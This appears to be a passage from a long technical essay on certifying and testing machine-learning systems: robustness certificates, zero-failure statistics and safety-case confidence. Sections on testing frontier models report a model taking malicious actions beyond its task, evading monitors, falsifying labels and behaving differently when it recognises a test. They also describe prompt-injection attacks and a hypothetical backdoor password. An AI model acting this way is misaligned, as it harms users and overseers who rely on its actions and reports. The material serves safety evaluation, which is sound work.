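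The carmaker has to estimate p from a limited number of votes. If the network gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, the carmaker can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.6, and 100,000 unanimous votes would raise it only to 1.9. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Researchers therefore often use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove most of the noise before the network classifies each copy.

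Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on images that the diffusion model had cleaned up badly. On ImageNet, they certified 74% of images as correct and stable within a radius of 0.5, 64% within 1 and 40% within 2. They tested only 100 images, so the true figure for a radius of 1 could easily be 55% or 73%. An attacker could also exceed a radius of 1 with changes that nobody would notice.

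Certification takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or about 108 seconds per image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a quick test that they calibrate on sample images. Their method needs 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000, including the vote that chooses the answer. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for full smoothing.

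But their guarantee holds only on average. On at most 5% of future images, over the long run, the test will wrongly approve an answer that an attacker has changed. If 5% of road signs are stop signs, the test could be wrong about every stop sign and the guarantee would still hold. The sample images must also resemble the images the car will encounter. Full smoothing does not need this premise, because its only random samples are noise that the program generates.

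### Layers that cannot magnify

A car could certify its reading with a single run of the network if the network had a small, known Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layer norms gave a constant of 59,049 for a sign reader with ten layers of norm 3. If every layer had norm 1, the product would be 1.

An engineer can get such layers by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. In two dimensions, for example, training can adjust an angle instead of four matrix entries, and every angle gives a rotation matrix with norm 1. Larger matrices need more complicated formulas, but the principle is the same. Brau and colleagues point out that a penalty encouraging matrices to be orthogonal is not enough, because training may stop before the matrices are orthogonal.

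A constrained network produces smaller margins, but each unit of margin certifies a larger radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero after a change of about 0.07 to the image. The constrained network's margin was only about 0.34, but this was enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

The loss in accuracy depends on the task. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained constrained networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Their best CIFAR-10 network, trained partly on artificial images, classified 92.7% of test images correctly and certified 81.7% within a radius of 0.14. ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was much harder.

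| Method on ImageNet | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | about 10,000 |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 1 | 79% | 64% | about 10,000 |
| LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

The comparison somewhat favors the smoothed classifier, which was built from large models that others had already trained. But the gap at a radius of 1 is far too large to be sampling error from using only 100 images. Constrained networks also cannot use standard attention layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

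An engineer can even enforce convexity, though in the network's input rather than its training loss. *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks* (Pfrommer, 2023) describes networks whose score is a convex function because certain weights can't be negative. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so if the score is 2 and the slope at that point is 4, the score stays positive within a distance of 0.5. This gives certificates only for positive scores, which is enough for a spam filter, since spammers try to make spam look harmless and nobody tries to make harmless messages look like spam. In practice, however, the restriction lowers accuracy. A purely convex network got only 73.4% of its own training images right when telling cats from dogs, although Pfrommer and his co-authors proved that some convex network gets all of them right.

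### What can still go wrong

An operation that guarantees the premise does so only if the program carries it out correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the software behind *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced a popular way to train networks for Lipschitz certificates. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This left the network's answers and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, but a bug made the software compute a far smaller constant. The software then reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and robust within a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

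They also found a flaw in the method itself. The software estimated a matrix's norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and measuring how much the vector stretched. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that calculates an upper bound on the norm, and proved that their code is correct. Rounding can cause similar errors. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so its matrices may be only approximately orthogonal. If each of 100 matrices stretched vectors by 0.1% too much, the true constant would be about 1.1 and the certified radii about 10% too large.

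Mistakes in adding noise are harder to notice. Sinha and colleagues processed each batch in 64 parts and added some of the noise to each. The standard deviation of the summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of parts, so each part needs an eighth of the total standard deviation. An engineer who divided by 64 instead would add only an eighth of the intended noise. The program would run normally and the model would probably be more accurate than expected, so nobody would have an obvious reason to look for a mistake. The privacy calculation also assumes that batches are sampled randomly in a particular way, which Sinha and colleagues had to build into their data pipeline.

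Smoothing has a small risk of error even when the program is correct. Researchers usually accept a 0.1% chance that the estimate of p is too high. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* points out that we should therefore expect some wrong certificates among thousands of images, and that this may be unacceptable where safety is critical. A carmaker can reduce this risk by using more noisy copies or accepting smaller radii, but can't eliminate it.

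The guarantee may also apply to the wrong unit. VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to one sequence, but a document could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For a short document with a copy in seven sequences, the standard conversion gives ε = 14, above the limit of 10 that practitioners commonly use. A personal detail that appears on hundreds of web pages has no meaningful protection.

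### When the price is worth paying

Private training makes most sense when the data is sensitive, many people can inspect the model, and the task depends on patterns that many examples share, as when a phone suggests the next word. It is a poor fit for a medical assistant that has to know about rare drug interactions, because the training would suppress those facts and the model might invent others. For deletion, retraining is better than noisy fine-tuning whenever the firm can afford it, and the published savings from fine-tuning are too small to change that for most firms.

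Whether certified robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often somebody attacks. Suppose an ordinary image classifier is right 80% of the time without an attack, but always wrong when an attacker alters the image within a radius of 0.14. LipNeXt is right 57% of the time without an attack and at least 41.2% of the time with one. LipNeXt is then guaranteed to be right more often overall only if attackers alter more than about 36% of the images. Few cars will ever encounter that proportion of altered signs, but a website that blocks banned pictures might, because the people uploading them have reason to keep altering them until they get through.

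Smoothing loses much less accuracy, so it can be worthwhile even if attacks are rare, provided there is time to run the network thousands of times. A hospital can wait two minutes for a certified reading of a scan, but a car approaching a junction can't.

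## How much testing can show without a proof

A carmaker or hospital that finds these requirements too demanding can test its network without changing it. Testing doesn't require a convex loss, a Lipschitz constant or added noise. But any conclusion about future failures still depends on a theorem with premises, and some AI systems now violate premises that engineers could once safely assume.

### The zero-failure rule

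Suppose a sign reader makes no mistakes in n trials. If the trials are independent and it fails each one with unknown probability p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

1. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
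2. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.
3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n.

| Target failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time needed, at one hour per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Running 1,000 copies side by side would still take 342 years to reach the last target. A single failure during testing raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the old test record doesn't apply to it.

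Some industries do set targets like these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software whose probability of failure must be at most 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of 1 to 10 hours. They concluded that no statistical method could show that software meets such a target. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults testers have already found and fixed, also require too much testing.

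Another apparent shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that the system fails only when both versions do. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of the first version's failures come from a misunderstanding that both teams shared, both fail together at least once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Ruling out that higher rate by testing would take 30 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates.

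Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how well a system's failure-free record predicts its future reliability. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%. A 99% chance of surviving the next year would require 99 years without failure. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in 10⁹ hours had prompted their work.

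According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

Many uses of AI have easier targets. A website that can tolerate one mistake in 1,000 needs only 3,000 trials without a mistake, which might take an afternoon. Whether the rule's premises hold then matters more than the number of trials.

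### What counts as a trial

A developer who asks a chatbot 100 questions, 100 times each, has 10,000 answers. If none is bad, the rule gives a limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if the chatbot always handles a given question either well or badly, the repetitions add nothing and the limit is 3%. The same problem arose with the hospital whose 55,000 scans came from only 500 patients. If failures instead occur at random, regardless of the question, all 10,000 answers count, but the limit applies only to those 100 questions.

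*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how failures are spread. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on single tries, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family. One weaker model did so for only 18.6% of families.

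Independent errors would account for most of the fall in the best models' scores, so these results don't show that the errors are strongly dependent. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. If the errors had all come from a few impossible families, the consistent score would have stayed near 97%. But each of the top five models got at least one answer right in every family. The errors are scattered, so a developer can't remove them by listing the kinds of question a model gets wrong.

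Scattered errors are a particular problem for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time, so each trial of such an agent should cover the whole task. Kelly and colleagues' exam doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because they chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be.

### Testing under the conditions of use

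The rule also requires the trials to resemble the system's actual work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a careful attempt to meet this condition. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new final turn for each. Another model simulated the replies of the tools Astra called. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 includes deleting cloud data without asking and 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

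Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a flag at level 4. By the zero-failure rule, Astra's rate of level-4 behaviour on such tasks is below about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow up to about 55 cases a day in a service that handles a million tasks daily. This calculation assumes that the monitor detects every case. If it misses half, the limit rises to about 1 in 9,000. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

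The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model compared real and simulated versions of the same task, it mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would have scored 50%. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that the results don't directly measure safety among outside customers.

Changing the situation can matter far more than running another 50,000 trials. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to solve extremely hard hacking problems with a tempting but forbidden shortcut nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Astra other hard hacking problems, in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond its task and took malicious actions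 such as attacking open-source software projects. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI could not have predicted the 12% failure rate in the institute's simulation by repeating its own test, however many times Astra passed. OpenAI had cautioned that its result of zero didn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### Systems that recognise a test

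A language model can pick up signs that it is in a test and change its behaviour, unlike a bridge, which behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 further runs, where the prompts explained the harm false labels would do, it never did. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate in those runs. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

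How much awareness weakens the evidence depends on which runs the model recognises. If Astra had recognised a random half of the 20,000 runs and behaved well only because of that, the other 10,000 would still count, and the limit would double to 0.03%. If it had recognised every run, there would be no limit. Recognition is unlikely to be random, though. Testers can easily imitate a request to fix a spreadsheet, but a convincing opportunity to steal a company's secrets is much harder to build. A model might therefore recognise few tests overall but most of the tests for serious misconduct.

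The written reasoning gives only a rough idea of how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without writing that it has. OpenAI warns that such reasoning may not stay visible as training continues. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that, without a change of course, future versions will always be aware of evaluations. That goes beyond the evidence, but testers can no longer simply assume that a model is unaware of being tested.

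Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its environment as simulated may act less carefully than it would with real systems. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and the UK institute doesn't yet know how far this explains Astra's attacks.

A partial check is to compare results with and without the tasks where a model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed such signs in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed them, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Visible awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though awareness that didn't appear in its reasoning still could.

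### At least this much, at most this much

Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so we can't use the zero-failure rule to bound the failures they will find. If one camera image in a trillion fools a sign reader, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows the network's weights may be able to calculate it. An audit imitates such an attacker and gives a lower bound on how much a system leaks or fails, while a sound certificate gives an upper bound.

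In privacy, both limits are values of ε, so they are easy to compare. If δ is 0 and some outcome has probability a when a record is in the data and b when it is not, the true ε is at least ln(a/b).

In the yes-or-no survey where people answer truthfully 75% of the time, the certificate gives an upper limit of ε = ln 3. An auditor can find a lower limit by reading the answers. People whose true answer is yes say yes 75% of the time, and the others say yes 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so the lower limit is also ln 3, and no better proof or attack could change the result.

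The tested and proven limits can also meet for a training algorithm. Annamalai constructed a non-convex loss for which the leak he measured from the final weights matched the proven limit for private training. But a loose proof or a weak attack can leave the two limits far apart, as in the two convex problems that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited.

Too few trials can also keep the limits apart. Suppose Anna's firm audits its deletion procedure by producing 20 networks that trained on her pictures and then deleted them, and 20 that never saw them, and the attack tells the two groups apart every time. The attack's success rate is then at least 86% and its false-alarm rate at most 14%, each with 95% confidence. The lower limit on ε is only ln(0.861/0.139), or about 1.8, so the audit could not rule out a certificate of ε = 2 even though the attack made no mistakes. With 1,000 networks of each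 kind, the same perfect attack would give a lower limit of 5.8. Because training so many networks is expensive, auditors often test many records in one run, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues did.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker was strong and had adapted to the defence. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to get past older GPT models. Resisting these prompts mainly shows that old attacks no longer work. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that was not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist the attackers it trained against. In a harder test, the attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns, and Astra succeeded only if it resisted every attempt.

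A high rate of resistance to attacks is less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. In another of OpenAI's tests, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model read while working. Before Astra, models resisted 96.23% of these attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79%. If attempts are independent, an attacker now needs about 330 tries for an even chance of success, up from 18. That is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 tries very quickly, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer. Users who got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release could choose their attacks after seeing the finished defence.

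### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Researchers have recently tried to get more out of each test by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A chatbot that gives a harmless answer to a query may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful one. A tester can calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the sentence's tokens.

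*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities to predict how the worst risk will grow with the number of queries. In a simplified example, a developer measures the risk of 1,000 queries and finds the following pattern.

| Share of queries | Risk of a harmful answer above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| *1 in 10,000 (forecast)* | *10⁻²* |

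If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the chance of seeing any harmful answer would have been about 1 in 6,000. But the first three rows form a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If the line continues, a service with 10,000 queries should get about one with a risk above 1%. The actual method fits a line to the riskiest queries using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. Its forecasts were successful for several kinds of harmful behaviour, for up to a thousand times as many queries as the developers had tested.

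*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of n new queries will carry a risk above some threshold. If a fraction F of queries falls below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one query in 1,000 is above it, the chance for 1,000 new queries is 63%. To check such forecasts, the researchers took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, 7,725 in all. They estimated F from 30% of these and compared the forecast with the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable at several thresholds.

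This is a fairly easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. If the researchers split the paraphrases at random, both groups contained paraphrases of almost every original query, so the test hardly shows how the forecast would do on new subjects. The formula can also underestimate the risk at high thresholds. If none of about 2,300 queries exceeds the threshold, the estimated F is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, but by the zero-failure rule up to 0.13% of queries, or about 1,300 in a million, could still exceed it.

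Extrapolating the line avoids that zero, but it requires the pattern to continue beyond the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. But a billion queries is a million times as many as a developer's test of 1,000, and the successful forecasts covered a factor of a thousand. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble those in the test. This may hold for ordinary customers if the developer samples past usage, but attackers look for unusual queries. The paper proposes updating the forecasts during deployment, when developers can check them against real queries.

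A line that fits perfectly can still miss a failure with a separate cause. Suppose a saboteur has trained a chatbot to give out dangerous instructions whenever a message contains a certain 20-character password. Ordinary messages don't make the chatbot any more likely to do this, so measuring their risks would not reveal that the password exists.

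## How a safety case should weigh a guarantee against tests

Testing would almost certainly miss the chatbot's hidden password, and a proof might rule it out, but only if the proof's premises held. A developer who has both a certificate and a test record must therefore decide how much each should count in the safety case.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) presents a method for assessing the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts and collider accidents, to which scientists often assign tiny probabilities. When an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, that figure assumes the expert's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure.

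The same reasoning applies to a certificate:

P(harm) = P(premises hold) × P(harm | premises hold) + P(premises fail) × P(harm | premises fail).

Here the premises include everything that must be right for the certified figure to apply, such as the software that computed it.

### What a stronger certificate buys

Suppose a warehouse robot has a certificate that it will injure somebody on at most 1 in 100,000 shifts, and its makers are 90% sure that the premises hold. They have also run it for 1,000 shifts among dummies without an accident. By the zero-failure rule, its accident rate is below about 3 in 1,000, whether or not the premises hold. The estimated risk per shift is

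0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.003 ≈ 0.00031.

| | Certified limit | Trust in the premises | Clean test shifts | Estimated risk per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Certificate 10,000 times stronger | 10⁻⁹ | 90% | 1,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ten times more tests | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 10,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A tenth of the doubt about the premises | 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 1,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
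| More tests and less doubt | 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The much stronger certificate hardly changes the estimate because nearly all the risk comes from the 10% chance that the premises fail. Even a perfect certificate is worth at most ten times as many tests if its premises have a 90% chance of holding, and at most a hundred times as many if they have a 99% chance. In the last row, the certified limit accounts for about three quarters of the risk, so a stronger certificate would lower the estimate substantially.

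The makers can compare costs in the same way. If 100 robots each work one shift a day, they can complete another 9,000 test shifts in three months, and those tests may be cheaper than a proof. An aircraft manufacturer that would need centuries of further tests has a much better reason to pay for the proof and the checking of its premises.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist at CERN's Large Hadron Collider who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would cause a black-hole disaster. If the reasoning behind this figure has even a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, it makes no difference whether the figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. People would do better to ask what would happen if the reasoning were wrong.

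One might object that an unknown error could just as well make the true risk lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is tiny, practically any other value is higher. The objection is stronger for a loose certificate. If a certificate limits a classifier's error to 40% and tests suggest 5%, the error would probably stay below 40% even if the certificate's premises failed.

### How much trust is reasonable

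Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The probability that all three are good enough is

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

For a certificate, the theory is the theorem, the model is the description of this particular network and its use, and the calculations are whatever produced the number. If these deserve 99.9%, 92% and 98% trust, multiplying them gives about 90% for the certificate as a whole. A computer-checked proof could raise trust in the theorem, but most of the doubt is about whether the description fits the network.

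Calculation errors are common even where people try hard to avoid them. Ord and colleagues cite studies suggesting that hospitals get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and that about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that nobody found for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

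Retractions give a rough guide to how often whole arguments are flawed. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is probably higher. Mathematical proofs may be more reliable than biomedical papers, but applying a theorem to a hospital's network also involves measurements and software. Anyone who claims to be 99.9% sure of a certificate should explain why it is so much more reliable than ordinary careful work.

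### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats 3 in 1,000 as the probability of an accident, but it is a 95% confidence limit. If the makers begin with no opinion about the accident rate, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on the next shift, which makes the limit about three times too pessimistic. The limit may also be too optimistic, because a robot with an accident rate of 4 in 1,000 would complete 1,000 shifts without an accident about 2% of the time.

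Some certificates make a similar allowance for bad luck. A generalization bound with δ = 0.05 can fail for up to 1 in 20 training sets even if all its premises hold, so the makers should include this 5% in their doubt. They can usually reduce δ without loosening the bound much. For a bound computed from 55,000 held-out examples, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the margin for chance from about 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points.

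The calculation also treats trust in the premises as independent of the test results, although a clean record can be evidence that the premises hold. If a false premise would lead to an accident on 1% of shifts, a robot with that false premise would be extremely unlikely to complete 1,000 shifts without one, so a clean record could make the makers much more confident in the premises. But if it would lead to an accident on only 1 shift in 10,000, the robot would have a clean record 90% of the time, and that record would be almost no evidence that the premise holds.

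Finally, an average risk per shift doesn't show how different the possible outcomes are. Over 10,000 shifts, the estimate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ comes to about three injuries. That figure averages a 90% chance that the premises hold, with 0.1 injuries expected, and a 10% chance that they fail, with up to 30 expected. A company that runs thousands of copies of a robot has to plan for the second case, because a false premise would affect all the copies at once.

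### When a premise is slightly false

If the makers know that a premise is false, their trust is zero and the formula reduces to the risk estimated from tests. Anna's firm knows that its loss is not convex, so the certificate does not support its claim of ε = 1.

A false premise may still be close enough to the truth. Ord and colleagues ask only that a theory be adequate for its purpose. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for most engineering but not for electron orbits. Showing that a certificate's premise is adequate requires another theorem, which limits how much the conclusion changes when the premise is slightly wrong.

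For a change in the source of the data, there is a simple one. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new sources give to any set of labelled inputs. The inputs that the network gets wrong are one such set, so

error on the new source ≤ error on the old source + d.

If a parcel sorter misreads at most 2% of labels and d is 3%, it will misread at most 5% of the new labels. A small change in the source therefore adds only a small error.

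The added error can still be too large for a system with a very strict target. With a certified limit of 10⁻⁵ and a d of only 1%, the new limit is about 1%, a thousand times higher. Engineers can get a tighter limit if they can show that no kind of input has become more than, say, three times as common. The error can then at most triple, to 3 × 10⁻⁵. But this condition fails if any new kind of input appears, and it is hard to establish for a robot that works among people.

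Convexity can fail much more abruptly. In the example with two valleys, deleting Anna's data moved the minimum by about 2, although the Newton step seemed accurate to within 0.001. A loss that is only slightly non-convex can do just as much damage. If we multiply the losses before and after deletion by 0.0001, the curvature never falls below −0.0004, so by that measure the loss is almost convex. But the valleys stay where they were, and the deletion still moves the minimum by about 2.

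A stricter definition of "slightly" gives a useful theorem. Suppose the loss is everywhere within b of some strongly convex function with constant K. Then the lowest point of the loss is within 2√(b/K) of the lowest point of that function. Any further away, the convex function would be more than 2b above its minimum, and the differences between the two functions can offset at most 2b. If K is 0.1 and b is one in a million, the distance is at most about 0.006, and a firm could add enough noise to hide it.

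Deep networks can't meet this condition either. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's answers and loss unchanged, so each minimum usually has another, equally low minimum elsewhere. If two such minima are a distance D apart, both must lie within 2√(b/K) of the same point, so b must be at least KD²/16. With K = 0.1 and D = 10, this is about 0.6, which is too large to count as a slight difference. A certificate for deep networks needs another way to compare the two models, such as Mu and Klabjan's use of the same starting weights.

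### Two lines of argument

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that the method is hopeless because any argument might be flawed, including one offered to remove the doubt. They answer that a second, independent argument still reduces the doubt. If each of two arguments has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

A certificate and a test record can be two such arguments. The robot's makers have so far assumed that their tests are valid. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the dummies move too little like people for the tests to count, and that the robot would injure someone on 10% of shifts if both the certificate and the tests were misleading. If the two doubts are independent, the estimate becomes

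0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.09 × 0.003 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0013.

This is four times the earlier estimate, and most of it comes from the 1% chance that both arguments fail.

Now suppose that the certificate and the tests both rely on the same study of how people walk through warehouses. Each argument still has a 10% chance of failing. But if there is a 5% chance that the study is wrong, and the remaining doubts are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is about 5.3%, and the estimated risk rises to about 5.4 in 1,000.

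*The Use of Multi-Legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a probability model of an argument that combines statistical testing with verification. In one plausible example, adding the second line of argument reduced doubt to a third of its previous level. Littlewood and Wright also found that a second line can lower overall confidence even when all its evidence is favourable.

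Evidence can look too good. Suppose an accident monitor normally raises about three false alarms in 1,000 shifts, and there is a 10% chance that somebody forgot to connect it. A working monitor would get through 1,000 shifts without an alarm only about 5% of the time. If the makers see no alarms in that period, the chance that the monitor is unconnected rises from 10% to about 69%, so the perfect record is mainly a reason to check the monitor.

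A proof and a test work best together when they depend on different things. In the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, for example, tests could find most of the bugs that lay outside the proofs. A generalization bound and a held-out test are a poorer combination because both assume that the examples resemble future data, so the developer can rely on neither if that premise fails.

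### Seven things that must all be true

A single line of argument usually depends on several claims all being true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, to part of a published argument about cyberattacks.

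In that part, the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The argument has seven components. Three are judgements that the evidence supports these time limits, three are claims that the evidence was the right kind, and the last is a claim that meeting all three limits is enough.

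Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities.

1. *Product.* If the components are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. For seven equally credible components to give 95%, each needs p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.3%.
2. *Sum of doubts.* The chance that at least one component is false is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the sum to 5%, each may have a doubt of only about 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence.

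Barrett and colleagues entered less demanding figures for illustration, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence. Multiplying all the figures gave a confidence of about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the method that sums them gave a confidence of zero. The full safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues consider even 99.3% extremely hard to reach for any of the claims in this small part.

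They also point out that the components are not really independent, because the same team and budget may be responsible for detection, revision and shutdown. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying the confidences requires it. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related. For seven components at 95% each, subtraction gives 65% and multiplication gives 70%. If the seven claims were either all true or all false, the confidence would be 95%.

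Shared causes of failure can help or harm a safety case, depending on how it combines its claims. If every claim has to be true, shared causes help because they leave fewer separate ways for the argument to go wrong. But they do harm when one argument is supposed to back up another, because the backup tends to fail when the first argument does.

These calculations can also penalize careful work. A developer who writes "the certificate applies" and gives that claim 95% confidence ends up with a higher total than one who lists seven premises and gives each 95%, even though the second developer has only made the doubts visible. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to adjust the result by hand to correct this, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make safety cases harder to compare. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest premise in one safety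 case than for comparing total confidence between two.

### Certificates and judgement in practice

The aviation regulator EASA asks applicants for generalization guarantees in its guidance on machine learning, but current bounds are far above the failure rates that aviation allows for its most critical systems. Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 12.4% for an unmodified network on CIFAR-10, whereas the most critical flight software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours.

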